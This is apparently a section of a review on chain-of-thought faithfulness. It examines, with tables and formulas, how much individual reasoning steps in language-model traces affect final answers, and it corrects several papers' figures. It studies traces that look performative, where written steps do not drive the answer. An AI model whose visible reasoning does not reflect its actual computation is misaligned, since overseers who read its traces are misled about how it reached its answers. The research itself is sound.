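Their results by layer raise the same concern. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability usually occurred in the last 13% of the layers, so the logit lens detects little until the model has almost finished computing a token. But when the researchers removed the answer's direction from the activations of a 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on MATH-500, the effect was largest halfway through the layers. Removing it there changed whether the answer was correct in 40% of 20 cases, compared with 10 to 20%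 in later layers. If activations can affect the answer before the logit lens can detect it, a step may contribute to the answer while the estimate stays flat.

### Where influence fades in short traces

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* approaches late steps without first dating commitment. The researchers altered one step, cut the trace after it, and measured the model's margin for the correct answer. The margin is the score of the correct answer's first token minus the highest score of any wrong token, scaled so that different models can be compared. The effect of the step is then:

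effect = 100 × (margin after the clean trace − margin after the altered trace) / |margin after the clean trace|

The reasoning horizon is the step with the highest average effect, excluding the first step. Later steps are reported to have negligible or negative influence. The table shows where the horizon fell for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Dyck-n is a bracket-matching task.

| Task | Steps in trace | Llama 3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
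|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Dyck-n | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

These positions fit poorly with the researchers' conclusion that early and middle steps matter most. For two models on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last step, so influence has no later steps in which to fade. According to the paper's text, GSM8K traces have six steps rather than eight, which would put the GSM8K horizons even later in the trace. The data support the narrower claim that influence often peaks shortly before the last few steps and then drops.

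Even that drop may mean either that the model relies little on late steps or that the earlier steps were already enough, as the researchers acknowledge. For early steps, the measured effect also includes the loss of every later calculation, which should make those steps look more important. The effect still peaked late, possibly because the altered result was then so close to the answer.

Grouping negligible and negative influence together is also misleading. Gemma-2-9B solved 99% of the PrOntoQA problems, yet its margin for the correct answer grew when the researchers altered a step and cut the trace. The effect went from −22.9 to −120.2 beyond the horizon, so late steps had a large but unhelpful influence on the model's confidence. The horizon is the point with the highest effect, not the largest absolute value, so in this case it marks where the intervention changed the margin least.

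### How much of a trace a model can do without

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its True Thinking Score, the average size of its necessity and sufficiency, is close to zero. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and almost 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, though some were self-checks.

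A step can score low even if it came before commitment. The score relies on forced answers, which can miss the effect of early plans, so the shares above probably include some of these early steps as well as steps that came too late to matter.

Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps was deleted, but it had generated the remaining steps with the deleted ones in its context, and might not have produced them otherwise. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by training a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 shortened traces. After training, it used 488 tokens per problem on MATH instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. They report a 66% reduction in tokens, but 488 is about two thirds of 732, so the reduction is 33%. On GSM8K, the trained model used 20% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

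This is better evidence that some of the text is unnecessary than any deletion from a finished trace, because the trained model had to reach its answers without writing the missing steps. It applies to roughly a third of the text, less than most deletion tests suggest.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, report much higher figures for longer traces. They cut 1,880 correct traces after each step, forced an answer, and defined redundancy from the first cut that gave the correct one:

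redundancy = 1 − (first step after which the forced answer is correct / number of steps)

They repeated the test with GPT-4o mini, a model from OpenAI that does not write long reasoning traces, answering from the same partial traces.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | MATH-500, hardest level (%) | MATH-500, GPT-4o mini answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | 69 | 59 | 58 |
| QwQ-32B | 93 | 91 | 85 | 60 |
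| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 68 | 61 | 46 | 52 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 91 | 91 | 83 | 31 |

In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, at least half of the correct traces needed only their first step. But the number of steps needed varied widely. QwQ-32B's traces on MATH-500 had 46 steps on average and needed 7.2 of them. Since at least half of the traces needed only one step, the others must have needed at least 13 on average. Redundancy fell for every model as problems became harder.

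Like Parekh and Goyal's commitment point, this measure depends on the first correct forced answer, even if the next step would change it. If B is correct in the A/B trace, redundancy is therefore 75%, although a model that has written step 3 still needs step 4. The measure also requires the correct answer, which isn't available to a model deciding whether to stop. Zhai and colleagues distinguish whether the model still needs a step from whether writing it was useless, and say that their measure addresses only whether the step is still needed.

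### Steps that each suffice

A step can seem less important than it is when another step in the trace can supply the same result. The invented values below illustrate the size of this effect in a version of the pens trace that does the subtraction twice, the second time as a check, and has no answer line.

| Text kept after s2 | Confidence in 28 |
|---|---|
| Both subtractions | 0.97 |
| Only the first | 0.95 |
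| Only the second | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.40 |

Removing either subtraction lowers confidence by 0.02, while removing both lowers it by 0.57.

Averaging over the order of removal gives a fairer result. Removing either subtraction first causes a loss of 0.02, and then removing the other causes a loss of 0.55, so each has an average effect of 0.285. These add up to the joint loss of 0.57. This average is called the Shapley value. Calculating it requires testing every combination of steps, so the amount of computation grows quickly. A trace with 20 steps has more than a million combinations.

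With forced answers, the credit instead depends on the order of the steps. The first subtraction raises confidence from 0.40 to 0.95, and the second raises it only to 0.97. If the model had written them in reverse order, the other subtraction would have received most of the credit. A step after the boundary can therefore appear to have no effect only because an equivalent step came first.

The True Thinking Score can detect such backups through its sufficiency term. The experiment with unrelated text, however, replaced one step and left all the others in place, so its scoring would have counted a step with a backup elsewhere in the trace as ignored.

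### Checks that find no error

A check can also be useful even if it rarely changes the answer. Suppose a model has the correct answer in 90 of 100 traces before it checks its work, and the check corrects five of the ten wrong answers and leaves the correct ones alone. The answer stays the same in 95 traces, but accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and the number of errors falls by half.

A study of post-commitment steps would miss this benefit. In the five corrected traces, the forced answer changes at the check, so any test that requires the answer to stay the same after commitment places commitment at the check or later. Only checks that changed nothing can count as post-commitment steps, so the finding that these steps leave the forced answer unchanged is partly a result of how researchers select them. To measure what checking contributes, an experimenter would have to prevent it in all 100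 traces and compare the final accuracy with and without it.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* includes an experiment close to the reverse of this. After a model had finished its trace, the researchers prompted it to verify each step, using 40 problems per benchmark. Average accuracy rose by 20.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 9.6 for the distilled 32B DeepSeek model, 3.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 for Gemma 3 27B. On GPQA-Diamond, Llama's accuracy rose from 0 to 40%. Guessing among the four choices would score about 25%, so many of the original responses probably lacked a readable answer, and part of the gain may come from supplying one. On PrOntoQA, Llama's accuracy fell from 87.5 to 65.0%, so further checking can also replace correct answers with wrong ones.

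Some checks have no effect even when there is an error to find. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which a model gave a wrong answer because of altered earlier steps, even though a correct self-check came after them. When they shifted the activations for the check in a direction associated with high-scoring steps, the model gave the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. Because they selected cases where the model ignored the check, the result doesn't show how common such cases are. They also forced an answer immediately after the check. If the model had been able to continue, it might have noticed the contradiction and reworked the problem.

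Zhai and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why models write so much after they could answer. They prove that if training rewards only a correct final answer, regardless of the trace's length, no finite expected length is optimal. Taken literally, this means a longer trace always earns a slightly higher expected reward, so the extra steps must help a little on average, even if nearly all of them change nothing in the trace where they appear. They recommend subtracting a penalty from the reward for each additional step, which would make a model stop once the expected benefit of continuing was smaller than the penalty.

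All these tests measure only a step's effect on the final answer. Scalena and colleagues warn that the text after the boundary may have other uses, such as adjusting the model's confidence or supporting later turns of a conversation. For example, if a user asks why the model rejected another solution, the reply may depend on a comparison the model wrote after its answer had settled.
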